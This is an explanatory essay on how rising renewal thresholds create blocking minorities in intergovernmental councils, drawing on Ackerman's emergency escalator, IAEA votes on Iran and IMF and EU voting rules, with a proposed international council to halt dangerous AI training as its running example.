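# Blocking minorities under rising renewal thresholds in intergovernmental councils

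## How a rising renewal threshold works and where the idea comes from

A rising renewal threshold is a voting rule for temporary measures, usually emergency powers. The measure expires after a few weeks or months unless a parliament or council votes to renew it. Each renewal needs more support than the last, for example a bare majority, then 60 per cent, then 70. Lawyers devised the rule for national legislatures with hundreds of members. In a council of states with ten or twenty seats, the same percentages mean that a handful of governments can decide whether a measure continues, and anyone drafting a treaty with such a rule needs to know in advance which governments those are.

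Because a measure ends by default unless its supporters assemble enough votes to renew it, opponents can end it by withholding their consent. Raising the renewal threshold therefore lowers the share of votes needed to end the measure. If renewal requires 80 per cent of the votes, a little over 20 per cent can block it. The effect reverses when a measure continues by default. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman points to Germany's Basic Law, under which a "state of defence" continues until majorities in both houses of parliament vote to end it. Raising the majority required under such a rule would make the emergency harder to end.

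Suppose a council of five states, with one vote each, has ordered a halt to some activity for thirty days. Extending the halt for another thirty days takes three yes votes at the first renewal, four at the second and five at the third. The number of yes votes that a renewal needs is its *renewal threshold*, and the sequence three, four, five is the *threshold schedule*. A *blocking minority* is a group of members whose refusal to vote yes is enough to defeat a renewal. The *blocking number* is the size of the smallest such group, and in this council it falls from three to two to one. The term "blocking minority" is a little loose at low thresholds, since three states out of five are a majority. At the third renewal every state has a *veto*, the power to defeat the decision by acting alone, although each still has only one vote.

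The result also depends on whether the threshold is a share of all seats or only of votes cast. On an *all-members basis*, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. On a *votes-cast basis*, which treaties usually express as "present and voting", only yes and no votes count. If two of the five states vote for the first renewal, one votes against and two abstain, the halt continues by two to one on a votes-cast basis but lapses on an all-members basis, where it needs three votes. A government that does not want to be seen voting against a safety measure can therefore help end it under the all-members rule by abstaining.

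### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wrote in early 2004 about terrorism and the detentions that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted governments to be able to act fast after an attack and to lose their extraordinary powers soon afterwards. He thought none of the models in older constitutions were good enough. A Roman dictator held office for six months and could not renew the term. Poland's president may declare an emergency for up to ninety days, and the lower house may extend it once, for sixty more. After that it must end even if the danger continues, and Ackerman thought such a gap between law and reality invited lawlessness. In Israel, by contrast, an emergency could last a year, a simple majority could renew it without limit, and the country had been in a state of emergency since its creation.

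His own proposal, which he called the "supermajoritarian escalator", sets no final date for an emergency but makes it steadily harder to renew. The executive may act alone only for as long as the legislature needs to convene and consider the matter, which he put at one week if it is in session and at most two if it is not. The emergency then expires unless a majority approves it, and that approval lasts two or three months. The first two-month renewal requires 60 per cent, the second requires 70 per cent, and every later one requires 80 per cent. The first 60 per cent vote therefore comes between two and four months after the emergency begins, and the first 80 per cent vote between six and eight months after it begins.

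Ackerman intended escalators to "give smaller and smaller minority parties veto power" over a majority that exploits an emergency for electoral gain. (A party or group of legislators with a "veto" in his sense is a blocking minority in the terms above.) In his example, an emergency ends when legislators vote 79 to 21 to continue it, because the vote falls short of 80 per cent. He did not expect a modern legislature to sustain 80 per cent for long unless the terrorists kept succeeding. He also wanted those minorities to know what they were voting on, so he proposed giving opposition members most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to the government's documents and report to the legislature before each vote.

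A government that falls short at 80 per cent could get round such a schedule by letting the emergency lapse, declaring a new one the next morning and starting again at a bare majority. Ackerman addresses this in a footnote. Under his rule, the threshold for a new emergency comes down only on the timetable by which it went up, so it starts at 80 per cent, drops to 70 after two months, and later falls to 60 and then 50. For a treaty drafter this is one of the more important lines in the essay, because without it any government willing to let a measure lapse for a day could avoid the higher thresholds.

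However, he does not specify whether his percentages, such as 60 per cent, are of all members or only of those who vote. The difference may be slight in a well-attended chamber of several hundred, but in a council of fifteen, two or three absent governments can decide the outcome.

### South Africa and Kenya

At least two countries have written a rising threshold into their constitutions, and both set it as a share of all members. Ackerman hailed South Africa's clause as the first of its kind. Under section 37, as published by Acts Online, a declaration of emergency lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and any later one needs at least 60 per cent of them. An emergency can therefore last almost four months before the 60 per cent threshold applies, and the threshold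 does not rise further.

Ackerman thought a single increase in the threshold was too little for a country where one party regularly won large majorities. In the 1999 election the African National Congress won 266 of the Assembly's 400 seats. A 60 per cent threshold requires 240 votes, so the party could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. Raising the threshold does not help the opposition block renewal until the threshold exceeds the number of votes the government can count on. The same applies to any council in which a group of states habitually votes together.

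Kenya's 2010 constitution sets a higher initial threshold and raises it sooner. Under article 58, a declaration lasts up to fourteen days. The National Assembly may then extend it, after a public debate, for up to two months at a time. The first extension needs the support of two-thirds of all members, and each later one needs three-quarters. A Kenyan emergency therefore faces the 75 per cent threshold after about ten weeks at most. At that point, an emergency on Ackerman's schedule would be facing its first vote at 60 per cent or still be running on a simple majority. Article 58 also allows the Supreme Court to rule on the validity of the declaration and of each extension, so the court can end an emergency too. Neither country's clause has a rule like Ackerman's against restarting the schedule at its lowest threshold.

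Neither country appears to have held a renewal vote at its higher threshold. When COVID-19 reached South Africa in 2020, the government declared a state of disaster under a separate statute, the Disaster Management Act, rather than using section 37. Solidarity (2021), a South African advocacy group, explained in a submission to Parliament that a state of emergency allows the government to depart from rights such as freedom of assembly, whereas regulations under a state of disaster must conform to the Bill of Rights and can be struck down by the courts if they do not. The opposition Democratic Alliance still challenged the Act in court. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs*, the questions before South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal included whether the declaration had in effect created a state of emergency, and whether Parliament's oversight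 of the executive had met the constitution's requirements. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of COGTA*, the Constitutional Court later noted that the Act makes the national executive primarily responsible for managing disasters.

A state of disaster leaves the Bill of Rights in force, which is a good reason to prefer it, so the government's choice does not prove that it was avoiding the 60 per cent rule. But the episode shows that a rising threshold applies only to the power it is attached to. An authority with a second power that achieves much the same result without renewal votes may never have to meet the threshold.

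### Councils of states

No current intergovernmental body appears to have a renewal threshold that rises in steps. The closest provision is in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created an Authority to govern deep seabed mining, with a Council of 36 states as its executive. The Council could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. An order needed the votes of three-quarters of the members present and voting, including more than half of all Council members. It was binding for no more than thirty days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus, which the Convention defines as the absence of any formal objection.

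This threshold schedule has one very large step. With all 36 members voting, an order needed 27 votes on the first day, so ten members could defeat it. Thirty days later, a single objection was enough to defeat it.

The Convention provided for conciliation when a state objected, but the process could outlast the order itself. The Council's president had up to fourteen days to establish whether any state would object, then three days to convene a conciliation committee, which had fourteen more to report. These periods could total 31 days, while an order could last only 30 without confirmation. An objecting state could therefore have waited for the order to expire, unless the others submitted the proposal to confirm almost as soon as the order was issued and then hurried every stage.

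All of this describes only the 1982 text. A later agreement on the seabed provisions, published in the United Nations Treaty Series (1994), prevails over the original wherever the two conflict, and its annex appears to set aside the paragraph that contains the thirty-day rule. The Council seems never to have issued an order under that rule. A drafter can cite the rule as proof that negotiators once accepted such a jump on paper, but it is not evidence of how governments behave when they face one.

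### The running example: a council that could halt AI work

No international agency has the power to halt AI development. One of the more detailed sketches of such an agency is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The agency's principal tool would be a limit on the computation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic). Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and developers' governments would have to report those between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. *A Tentative Draft* states that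 it was written by people who are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that many of its numbers are guesses. It is still usable here because it provides what the calculations need, a council of known size with written voting rules.

Those rules are in *Article III*. An Executive Council of fifteen members oversees the agency. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other ten go to states elected for two-year terms with regard to geographical balance. Each member has one vote, and the permanent members have no veto, unlike in the Security Council. Most decisions need a majority, but appointing or recalling the Director-General, who heads the agency, needs two-thirds. Ten members make a quorum. Half of the elected seats come up for election every year,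 so the terms of five of the states that first voted on a twelve-month measure will end before the measure does.

If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of the computer clusters subject to monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Lowering the FLOP limit would halt every training run above the new limit in every country that had joined the treaty. Such a change lasts for thirty days, after which it needs the Council's approval to remain in effect. Council members have 24 hours to seek consensus. If they don't reach it, a majority of those present and voting decides.

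If all fifteen members vote, that majority is eight. It can be much smaller, because only votes cast count. If ten members attend and four abstain, a vote of four to two keeps the halt in force. The Council also has to approve the change only once. The draft sets no further expiry date, so there is no second renewal at which a threshold could rise.

In one respect the draft goes in the opposite direction from Ackerman, because Council members can keep an emergency restriction more easily than they can relax an existing one. Exempting an activity that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or work on self-driving vehicles, takes a two-thirds vote of the Council. Article IV also gives the agency a power to stop work that has no time limit. If monitoring of a reported training run reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency may pause that run, or a whole class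 of runs, until it considers them safe to resume. If the Council had to renew the Director-General's changes by ever larger majorities while pause orders continued without a vote, the agency would have good reason to use pause orders instead, much as South Africa's government had a second statute available.

A revised version of the treaty keeps the thirty days but replaces the Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, proposes a council initially made up of only the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. An urgent change lasts beyond thirty days only if neither state objects. One member can therefore block even the first renewal, so raising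 the threshold for later renewals would change nothing. The council may admit further members, but under the same rule each would also have a veto. No proposal published in 2026 appears to add a rising threshold to either design.

The running example therefore combines two texts that were not written to go together. It takes the fifteen-seat Council from the first draft, with one vote for each state, and applies Ackerman's schedule to a halt on dangerous AI work. The Director-General's thirty days replace the week or two that Ackerman allows the executive. The first renewal then needs a majority, the second 60 per cent, the third 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. If the percentages are of all members, 80 per cent means twelve of the fifteen votes, so any four governments could end the halt by withholding their votes. The United States and China, which Scher and colleagues describe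 as the centres of most frontier AI development, hold permanent seats in that Council and would need only two more governments to join them. They are the clearest cases of what can be called *frontier-AI states*, those that host developers or computing capacity at the leading edge of the field. The example also assumes that the agency cannot escape the schedule by issuing an open-ended pause order or by declaring the same halt again the day after it lapses.

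## Counting the states that can end a measure when each has one vote

When each state has one vote, finding the blocking number takes two steps. The first converts the renewal threshold into a whole number of yes votes, *q*. For a percentage of all members, multiply it by the number of seats, *n*, and round any fraction up, because a smaller number of votes would fall short of the percentage. A majority means more than half, which is eight votes out of fifteen or nine out of sixteen. The second step is a subtraction:

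blocking number = *n* − *q* + 1

In a council of fifteen, a renewal that requires 80 per cent of all members needs twelve votes. If three states refuse to vote yes, the other twelve can still carry it. If a fourth refuses, only eleven votes remain and the measure lapses, so the blocking number is 15 − 12 + 1 = 4.

The table applies this to Ackerman's schedule, using the fifteen-seat Council of the running example and a council of 35 seats. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has 35 seats, and its votes on Iran are a useful test of the arithmetic.

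| Renewal threshold (all members) | Yes votes needed, 15 seats | Blocking number, 15 seats | Yes votes needed, 35 seats | Blocking number, 35 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| 60 per cent | 9 | 7 | 21 | 15 |
| 70 per cent | 11 | 5 | 25 | 11 |
| 80 per cent | 12 | 4 | 28 | 8 |

At 80 per cent, roughly a quarter of the seats can block in either council. The share would be a little smaller in a national parliament, but the number of people involved would be very different. In South Africa's 400-seat National Assembly, 81 members would have to withhold their votes, which in practice means a large party or several smaller ones. In a council of fifteen, one government needs three others. (The five permanent members, acting together, could end the halt from the 70 per cent renewal onwards.)

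No state in the fifteen-seat Council ever gets a veto under this schedule. A single state can block a measure only when the threshold requires every vote, which happens above 14/15, or 93.3 per cent, with fifteen seats and above 97.1 per cent with 35. An 80 per cent threshold gives each member a veto only in a council of four or fewer.

Researchers on voting use the term "blocking coalition" in two senses. In the broader and more common sense, Sozański (2014) explains in *The Conception of Blocking Power as a Key to the Understanding*, it is any group without which the remaining members cannot pass a measure. The blocking numbers in the table use this sense. In the narrower sense, which Sozański prefers because it matches how politicians talk, the group must also be unable to pass a measure by itself.

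At a simple majority in a council of fifteen, no group meets the narrower definition, because it takes eight states to stop a renewal and any eight can also carry one. At 60 per cent, groups of seven or eight can stop a renewal but cannot carry one. At 80 per cent, the same is true of groups of four to eleven. Four governments that would accept a narrower halt can therefore end the existing one, but if the replacement also needs twelve votes, they can't adopt it unless eight other states agree.

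### Rounding and wording

In a small council, different percentages can require the same number of votes. Each of fifteen seats is worth 6.7 percentage points, so 75 per cent comes to 11.25 votes and rounds up to twelve, while 80 per cent is exactly twelve. Four states can therefore block at either threshold, and adding a 75 per cent step between 70 and 80 has no effect. A schedule of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 per cent requires nine, ten, eleven, twelve and twelve votes. Kenya's three-quarters threshold and Ackerman's 80 per cent would likewise be identical in this Council. With 35 seats they differ by one vote, 27 against 28.

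Rounding to the nearest whole number would be a mistake, because it would turn 11.25 into eleven, which is only 73.3 per cent of fifteen votes. If the treaty's secretariat used eleven and the opponents used twelve, the two sides would disagree about whether an 11–4 vote had kept the halt in force, and developers would urgently need an answer.

The choice between "at least" and "more than" can matter just as much when the percentage gives a whole number of votes, as 60 and 80 per cent do in councils of fifteen and 35. In a council of fifteen, "more than 80 per cent" raises the requirement from twelve yes votes to thirteen and lowers the blocking number from four to three. "More than 60 per cent" raises the requirement from nine votes to ten and lowers the blocking number from seven to six. At 70 per cent the wording makes no difference, because 70 per cent of fifteen is 10.5 and both versions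 require eleven votes.

The blocking number also changes in steps as a council grows or shrinks. With a threshold of 80 per cent of all members, it is three for councils of ten to fourteen seats, four for fifteen to nineteen, and five for twenty. Adding four states to the fifteen-seat Council would therefore leave the blocking number at four, while removing one would reduce it to three.

### Absences, abstentions and the quorum

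On an all-members basis, a state that doesn't vote yes counts against renewal, whatever its reason. Four states can therefore end the halt at an 80 per cent renewal even if none of them wants it to end. Two might abstain on principle, a third might be waiting for instructions from a new government, and the fourth might have lost its vote over unpaid dues.

When a state has lost its vote, its seat has the same effect as a no vote on every renewal until it pays. With one seat suspended and twelve yes votes still required, only three of the other fourteen states have to refuse to block a renewal. The treaty could exclude the suspended seat from the total, but at 80 per cent this would make no difference, because 80 per cent of fourteen is 11.2, which rounds up to twelve. At 70 per cent, excluding the seat lowers the requirement from eleven votes to ten, so it again takes five states to block.

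When the threshold is a share of votes cast, the number of noes needed to defeat a renewal depends on how many members vote yes or no, which nobody knows until the meeting. The next table gives the number of noes needed at several levels of participation. Ten is the draft treaty's quorum, and six votes would be cast if ten members attended and four abstained.

| Renewal threshold (votes cast) | 15 votes cast | 12 votes cast | 10 votes cast | 6 votes cast |
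|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8 noes | 6 noes | 5 noes | 3 noes |
| 60 per cent | 7 noes | 5 noes | 5 noes | 3 noes |
| 70 per cent | 5 noes | 4 noes | 4 noes | 2 noes |
| 80 per cent | 4 noes | 3 noes | 3 noes | 2 noes |

If only ten of the fifteen members vote, three noes are enough to block a renewal that needs 80 per cent of votes cast, since seven to three is 70 per cent. Blocking is still easier when the threshold is a share of all members, even though it then takes four members rather than three, because members who do not vote count towards the four. In this case the five who did not vote are already enough to block the renewal. For a given percentage, any renewal that passes as a share of all members also passes as a share of votes cast. On the votes-cast basis, opponents have to vote no, though fewer of them need to do so when participation is low.

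As the threshold rises, each no vote offsets more yes votes. One no offsets one yes under a bare majority, one and a half at 60 per cent, and four at 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a renewal therefore fails if the noes exceed a quarter of the yes votes. For example, a renewal with twenty yes votes passes with five noes and fails with six.

Counting only votes cast can let very few states renew the measure, even at the highest threshold. If only six states vote, a five-to-one result exceeds 80 per cent, so a third of the Council can keep a worldwide halt in force. The 1982 seabed rule guarded against this by also requiring the votes of more than half of all members. In a council of fifteen, the same condition would require at least eight yes votes. It would also restore some blocking power to states that don't vote, since eight of them could together defeat a renewal.

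Opponents can also block a renewal by denying the Council a quorum. If six of the fifteen states stay away, no vote can be held and the halt expires. At the first renewal, opponents need eight states to vote it down but only six to boycott the meeting. At the 60 per cent renewal, they need seven to vote it down and six to boycott. A boycott does not help them at 70 and 80 per cent, where five and four no votes are enough. Allowing for the quorum, the smallest groups that can end the halt at the four successive renewals have six, six, five and four members, compared with eight, seven, five and four in the first table. The result is the same on either basis of counting.

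### Votes on Iran at the IAEA, 2006 to 2026

How much the basis of counting matters depends on how often states abstain. The IAEA Board is a useful example because its 35 members have one vote each and have repeatedly split in votes on Iran's nuclear programme.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations under its agreement with the agency. Jones (2025), in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*, reported that nineteen members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote. Nineteen is 54.3 per cent of all 35 members and 86.4 per cent of the 22 who voted yes or no. A renewal with the same votes would have fallen two votes short of a threshold of 60 per cent of all members, but would have passed a threshold of 80 per cent of votes cast. With 22 votes cast, the 80 per cent threshold would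 have required eighteen yes votes, the same number as a bare majority of the full Board.

Only three governments opposed the resolution. With a threshold of 60 per cent of all members, the other thirteen that did not vote yes would have brought the total to sixteen, one more than needed to block it. An analyst who counted only the opponents would have missed most of that blocking minority.

Earlier resolutions had more support. In February 2006 the Board adopted one by 27 votes to three with five abstentions, according to the country-by-country tally in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* records that in November 2009, after the discovery of a secret enrichment plant, 25 members voted for a rebuke, three voted against, six abstained and Azerbaijan was absent. Support was highest in November 2011, when 32 members voted for, two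 voted against and one abstained, according to the Iran Primer's *New Resolution on Iran and U.S. Reaction*. In September 2012, the Arms Control Association reported, 31 voted for, only Cuba voted against and three abstained.

Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, reports 26 votes in favour and 2 against in November 2022. It does not list abstentions, but neither basis for the count requires them, because one uses the total number of seats and the other uses the total of yes and no votes. By June 2024 support had dropped to 20, with Russia and China against and 12 members abstaining, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024).

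In November 2025, five months after the finding of non-compliance, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, according to diplomats cited in the news report *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran*. Two resolutions followed in 2026. The first passed on 10 June by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The second, on 9 September, reported Iran to the UN Security Council and passed by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

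The next table compares these ten votes with Ackerman's thresholds. It leaves out four resolutions from the same period (December 2015, June 2020, June 2022 and November 2024), for which the IAEA's list gives no vote counts.

| Vote | For / against / neither | Share of all 35 members | Majority (18) | 60% (21) | 70% (25) | 80% (28) | Share of votes cast | All four thresholds, votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
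| February 2006 | 27 / 3 / 5 | 77.1% | passes | passes | passes | fails | 90.0% | passes |
| November 2009 | 25 / 3 / 7 | 71.4% | passes | passes | passes | fails | 89.3% | passes |
| November 2011 | 32 / 2 / 1 | 91.4% | passes | passes | passes | passes | 94.1% | passes |
| September 2012 | 31 / 1 / 3 | 88.6% | passes | passes | passes | passes | 96.9% | passes |
| November 2022 | 26 / 2 / 7 | 74.3% | passes | passes | passes | fails | 92.9% | passes |
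| June 2024 | 20 / 2 / 13 | 57.1% | passes | fails | fails | fails | 90.9% | passes |
| June 2025 | 19 / 3 / 13 | 54.3% | passes | fails | fails | fails | 86.4% | passes |
| November 2025 | 19 / 3 / 13 | 54.3% | passes | fails | fails | fails | 86.4% | passes |
| June 2026 | 21 / 3 / 11 | 60.0% | passes | passes | fails | fails | 87.5% | passes |
| September 2026 | 23 / 3 / 9 | 65.7% | passes | passes | fails | fails | 88.5% | passes |

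All ten resolutions clear 80 per cent of votes cast. Seven clear 60 per cent of all members, five clear 70 and only two clear 80. For these resolutions, the choice of basis therefore matters more than the choice of percentage. A drafter could raise the threshold from a majority to 80 per cent of votes cast without changing any outcome, but moving from 80 per cent of votes cast to 60 per cent of all members would defeat three resolutions.

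Several results depended on a single vote. In 2006 the resolution was one vote short of 80 per cent of all members, so a yes from any of the five abstaining governments (Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa) would have been enough. In 2024 it was one vote short of 60 per cent. In June 2026, the 21 votes were exactly 60 per cent, which meets a threshold of "at least 60 per cent" but not "more than 60 per cent".

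One member could not vote in September 2026 because it was in arrears, according to diplomats who spoke to AP for *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*. Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* had earlier relayed a report that the Board did not allow Venezuela to take part in the June vote. If a treaty excluded such a seat from the total, none of the 2026 results in the table would change, although the September resolution would have been one vote short of 70 per cent instead of two.

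The last four votes can also be treated as four renewals of one measure under Ackerman's schedule. If the thresholds were a share of all members, the 19 votes of June 2025 would have met the majority threshold. The 19 votes in November would have fallen two short of 60 per cent, ending the measure even though support had not fallen since the first renewal. Support then rose to 23 by September 2026, but the fourth renewal would have needed 28. If the thresholds were a share of votes cast, the measure would have survived all four renewals.

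At a threshold of 80 per cent of votes cast, renewal would have depended on the abstaining governments continuing to abstain. Nineteen yes votes are enough against four no votes but not against five. In June 2025 three governments voted no and eleven abstained, so two of those eleven could have defeated a renewal by voting no.

The states that could block a measure also change as membership rotates. In September 2005, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005), a resolution on Iran had 22 votes in favour, one against and twelve abstentions, three short of 70 per cent of all members. Less than five months later, the February 2006 resolution had 27 votes in favour and would have passed at 70 per cent. The two lists of countries show that ten of the 35 seats had changed hands. Of the twelve governments that abstained in 2005, five had left the Board, five (Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen)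 had switched to yes, and only Algeria and South Africa abstained again. Five seats on the draft treaty's Council are up for election every year, so anyone planning for its later renewals could work out how many states would be able to block them, but could not identify all of those states in advance.

These votes are of limited use to a drafter because the governments that cast them knew that a simple majority was enough. The IAEA's notice on the 2011 resolution, for example, records only that the Board adopted it "by a majority". In June 2025 a government could abstain to protect its relations with both sides, knowing that the resolution would pass anyway, and the sponsors had little reason to seek a twentieth or twenty-first vote. Under a 60 per cent rule, the sponsors might have found those two votes, or softened the text until they did. Some of the nineteen supporters might also have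 withheld their votes once those votes became decisive.

The record also includes only resolutions that passed, and sponsors may have held back others they expected to lose. All ten made demands of Iran, whereas a halt on AI work would restrict some of the governments voting on it. Those governments would have stronger reasons to vote no than most members of the IAEA Board had, so a votes-cast threshold that the Iran resolutions cleared comfortably could be much harder for a halt to meet.

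## Finding the veto holders when votes are weighted or two majorities are required

In a *weighted council*, where members hold different numbers of votes, counting the states that refuse to vote yes is no longer enough. Their shares of the vote have to be added up. Suppose a renewal needs at least a share *q* of all votes, and a group with a combined share *b* withholds its support. The other members can supply at most 1 − *b*. The renewal fails if that is less than *q*, so a group can block when

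*b* > 1 − *q*

At a threshold of 80 per cent, a single state with more than 20 per cent of the votes has a veto. Exactly half the votes is enough to block a decision that requires a bare majority.

An analyst can find the blocking number by adding up the states' shares, from largest to smallest, until the total is big enough to block. The blocking number is the number of states added. This method gives only one of the smallest blocking groups, and others may exist, including groups without the largest state. The analyst needs to know these too, because the largest state may well support the measure.

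In a hypothetical council of ten states, A has 30 per cent of the votes, B has 15, C, D and E have 10 each, and five small states have 5 each.

| Renewal threshold (all votes) | Share needed to block | Blocking number | Smallest blocking groups with A | Smallest blocking groups without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50% or more | 3 | A, B and any third state; or A and two of C, D and E | B, C, D, E and one small state |
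| 60 per cent | more than 40% | 2 | A and B | B, C, D and E |
| 70 per cent | more than 30% | 2 | A and any other state | B and two of C, D and E |
| 80 per cent | more than 20% | 1 | A alone | B and one of C, D and E |

With one vote each, the same ten states would have blocking numbers of five, five, four and three.

The blocking number is two at both 60 and 70 per cent, but A's position is much stronger at 70. At 60 per cent only B is large enough to block with A, so B can demand large concessions for its help. At 70 per cent a small state with 5 per cent of the votes is as useful to A as B is. At 80 per cent A can block alone. The small states are therefore most valuable to A at the third renewal and of no value to it at the fourth. By then, however, the five small states together hold 25 per cent of the votes and can block as a group.

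The other nine states hold exactly 70 per cent, so A gets its veto one renewal earlier if the treaty requires "more than 70 per cent" rather than "at least 70 per cent".

A state can also have votes that never affect the result. Between 1958 and 1973, the Council of Ministers of the EU's predecessor gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority was twelve of the seventeen votes. Petróczy and Csató (2024), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, recount the finding, first published by Brams and Affuso in 1976, that Luxembourg had no power. Every other state had an even number of votes, so the other states in favour of a proposal always had either at least twelve votes or at most ten, and adding Luxembourg's one vote could not change the result.

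If the threshold had been thirteen, Luxembourg would have been as powerful as Belgium or the Netherlands. Any one of the three could have blocked a decision with one large state, or all three could have blocked it together. At fourteen, the threshold under an 80 per cent rule, Luxembourg would again have had no influence, while France, Germany and Italy would each have had a veto. Raising a threshold can give a small state blocking power at one step and remove it at the next, so each step of a threshold schedule has to be tested separately.

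### The United States and the IMF's 85 per cent rule

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has the best-known veto of this kind. Each member has basic votes plus votes based on its quota, which sets its financial contribution (IMF, 2026). On 30 April 2025, the United States had 16.49 per cent of the votes, followed by Japan with 6.14, China with 6.08, Germany with 5.31, and France and the United Kingdom with 4.03 each (IMF, 2025).

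Several kinds of IMF decision need 70 or 85 per cent of the total voting power, counted across all members. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists interest charges and the suspension of a member's voting rights at 70 per cent. Changing quotas, selling gold and expelling a member need 85 per cent. Members with more than 15 per cent of the votes can block a decision that needs 85 per cent, so the United States has a veto. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* described that veto as still in place in October 2026.

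The next table applies Ackerman's thresholds, and then the IMF's 85 per cent, to the April 2025 votes. The Fund has 191 members.

| Threshold (total voting power) | Blocking number | Largest members, added until they can block |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9 | United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, United Kingdom, Italy, India, Russia |
| 60 per cent | 6 | United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, United Kingdom |
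| 70 per cent | 4 | United States, Japan, China, Germany |
| 80 per cent | 2 | United States, Japan |
| 85 per cent | 1 | United States |

At a threshold of 80 per cent, the United States could block with any one of Japan, China, Germany, France or the United Kingdom, but not with Italy, because the two together have only 19.5 per cent of the votes. The United States could block alone once the threshold exceeds 83.51 per cent.

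Other members can block at 85 per cent if they act together. Japan and China have 12.2 per cent between them and would need only one of Germany, France, the United Kingdom or Italy to join them. The 27 members of the European Union hold 25.5 per cent, which is enough to block at 80 or 85 per cent but not at 70, where they would need more than 30. Adding the United Kingdom would give them only 29.5 per cent, but adding any one of the United States, Japan or China would take them past 30. Within the EU, the five members with the most votes (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) have 16.0 per cent, so they could block at 85 without the rest.

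Those totals count each country's votes separately, as the IMF's Board of Governors does. On the Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, 25 directors cast the votes, and most represent a group of countries. Nine directors between them cast the EU members' votes. Spain is in a group with Mexico and five other Latin American countries, and Ireland is in one with Canada. The 25.5 per cent is therefore harder to assemble there than on the Board of Governors.

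This difference matters because the IMF's emergency rule involves both boards. Under Article XXVII of the Fund's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, the Executive Board can suspend certain provisions, including those on drawing and repaying the Fund's money, for up to a year if an emergency threatens the Fund's activities. Suspending them takes 85 per cent of the total voting power. The Board of Governors can extend the suspension for up to two more years, again by 85 per cent, if it finds that the emergency continues. The Executive Board can end a suspension at any time by a majority of the total voting power.

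Starting a suspension takes as large a majority as extending one, so the United States can prevent a suspension altogether, or agree to one year and refuse any more. It can't end a suspension by itself in the middle of the year, because that would take more than half the votes and at least nine members. A veto over renewal lets a state end a measure only when it comes up for renewal, so the length of each period matters as much as the threshold. Under the running example's thirty-day halt, a state with a veto would wait at most a month to use it, while at the IMF it could wait a year.

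The veto also gives the United States some protection against losing it. Its share is only about one and a half percentage points above the 15 per cent it has to exceed, and the members have agreed to develop a new quota formula. But quotas, which largely determine votes, can change only with 85 per cent of the votes and the consent of the member whose quota is changing. A government can therefore block a new distribution that would end its veto. In a treaty on AI, a state that gained a veto at the final renewal could also block changes to the voting shares if they required a similar majority.

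The original threshold for changing quotas was lower, at four-fifths of the voting power, according to the 1944 Articles as reproduced by govinfo, the US government's online archive. The United States did not need a higher threshold to have a veto then, because its initial quota was 2,750 million dollars, or 31 per cent of the 8,800 million that the schedule in the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* adds up to. With today's 16.49 per cent of the votes, it would have no veto under the original rule. Analysts who test a threshold schedule against current shares should therefore repeat the test whenever the shares or the thresholds change.

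A pending increase in IMF quotas shows how a government can withhold consent from something it supports. The Board of Governors approved a 50 per cent increase in December 2023, but each member must also consent to its own increase. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025) reported that by 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented, which was not enough. Yaregal's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (2026) reported that the Fund later moved the deadline to 15 November 2026. IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* reported that the US Treasury Secretary was still seeking Congress's approval in October 2026. If governments needed their legislatures' approval before voting to renew a halt on AI work, a state with a veto could end the halt simply because its legislature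 had not acted within thirty days.

### Two majorities in the EU Council

A *double majority* requires a proposal to pass two thresholds. The Council of the European Union, in which each of the 27 member governments has a seat, uses one for many of its decisions. At least 55 per cent of the states (fifteen) must vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Both percentages are calculated over all members, whether or not they vote.

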